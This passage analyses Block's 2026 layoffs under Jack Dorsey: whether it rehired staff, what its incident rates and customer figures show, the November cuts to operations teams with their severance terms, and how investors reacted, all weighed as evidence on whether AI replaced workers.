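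### Mistakes, rehiring and service quality

Dorsey admitted in April that Block had made mistakes in the cuts, but this does little to show why Block made the cuts. A small group chose the 4,000 jobs in three weeks, and it would have made mistakes whether it was removing idle staff, replacing people with AI or trying to impress investors.

The number of jobs Block had to refill would be much more informative. Block's letters for the first two quarters don't mention rehiring any dismissed employees, but they also give no headcount, so outsiders could easily miss a few hundred rehires. Large-scale rehiring is unlikely, because Block could hardly have projected savings of $800 million or more if it had brought back that many people. The smaller fall in product development spending in the third quarter could reflect some new hiring, higher pay or higher AI costs.

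The only expansion Block reported was in field sales, where staff visit shops and restaurants to sign them up. It added to this team in the United States and abroad in the same quarter it announced the layoffs. This suggests Block didn't think AI could do the job, and Ahuja had said in March that sales hiring would continue. The expansion isn't evidence that Block regretted the cuts.

Block reported that the rate of incidents after a change to production code was over 70% lower in the first quarter than a year earlier, and over 40% lower than in the previous quarter. It credited both AI and a wider effort to make its systems reliable. A rise in software failures would be a clearer sign that Block had lost people it needed.

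Most of that quarter came before the layoffs, which Block announced on day 57 of 90. But Block said the rate had kept improving in the two months afterwards. The rate also measures incidents per change, and Block was making many more changes. If the number of changes had more than tripled over the year, customers would have experienced as many incidents as before, even with a 70% lower rate. Block did not publish the total.

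Block did not visibly lose customers. Cash App had 59 million monthly active accounts in March and 60 million in September, and Square handled $76.4 billion of payments in the third quarter, 14% more than a year earlier. These figures are moderate evidence that Block still had enough engineers. They are much weaker evidence about customer support or compliance, because Block has not published waiting times, complaints or the number of unresolved cases. People also tend to put up with poor support for a while before they move their wages or their shop's card payments elsewhere.

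### The November cuts

Block began cutting jobs again on 4 November, the day after it reported its third-quarter results. The cuts affected both Cash App and Square. Business Insider saw a message telling employees that Block was eliminating their roles, and Baller Alert summarizes that reporting in detail. Block declined to comment and has not said how many people lost their jobs.

The message named the Customer Operations, Risk Operations, and Learning & Content Operations teams. It described fewer roles, changed responsibilities, and some new reporting lines. It said the remaining employees would focus on more complex work and Block would be "using better tools to handle routine tasks". The message did not specifically mention AI.

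The severance may total nearly as much as in February, but more of it now depends on signing a separation agreement. Dismissed employees in the United States get at least seven weeks' pay plus a week for each year of service, while the February package began at 20 weeks. Those who sign can also receive pay for a 90-day period in which they don't work. If this is added to the seven weeks, the total is about 20 weeks. Health coverage drops from six months to three, unless employees also remain insured during the 90 days. The $5,000 payment is unchanged.

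The new round came only eight months after Dorsey had argued for a single large cut. It was at least Block's fifth in under three years, after rounds in January 2024, March 2025 (931 people), and early and late February 2026. It plainly conflicts with his argument, though how seriously depends on the size of the cuts. Large companies commonly reorganise three teams at a time, but another thousand dismissals would undermine much of it.

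The new round also makes it harder to believe that February's cut followed a precise plan. Either Dorsey's team calculated too high a minimum headcount, or the minimum fell during the year because the tools improved. Better tools would fit his explanation well, since support and risk teams handle many routine cases that newer AI agents might take over. But that would also mean AI could not yet do this work in February, which supports the view that much of what Dorsey expected from AI was still to come.

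Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026) gives Dorsey's complaint about the chain of command as his reason for the February layoffs. That complaint explains much less about November, when Block was cutting routine work in operations teams.

The November cuts are modest evidence that AI is replacing some people at Block. The phrase "better tools" probably refers at least partly to AI, but it could also cover ordinary software, and outsiders can't check whether contractors took on some of the work. The November cuts are stronger evidence that the February cuts had not left these teams badly short of staff, since managers who were struggling to keep up would be unlikely to shrink their teams further. Block's managers may still be wrong about how many people they need. The company was cutting risk staff while its loan losses were rising and a money-laundering case was pending, and mistakes in that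 work can go unnoticed for a long time.

The quiet wording also counts a little against the theory that Block cuts jobs to look ready for AI. A company with that aim would have had good reason to tell investors that AI had made support and risk staff unnecessary too. But Block may have avoided that claim because of the criticism in February, or because the round was too small to advertise.

Block's shares were up 16% that afternoon, according to *Block Surges 16% on Earnings Beat and Raised Outlook* (Moadel, 2026), almost as much as on the day after the February announcement. The wider market was up 1.7% this time, whereas in February it had been falling. Even so, good results and a higher forecast were evidently enough to raise the shares about as much, without 4,000 layoffs or a new theory of the company. That makes it less certain that investors in February were rewarding Dorsey's explanation.
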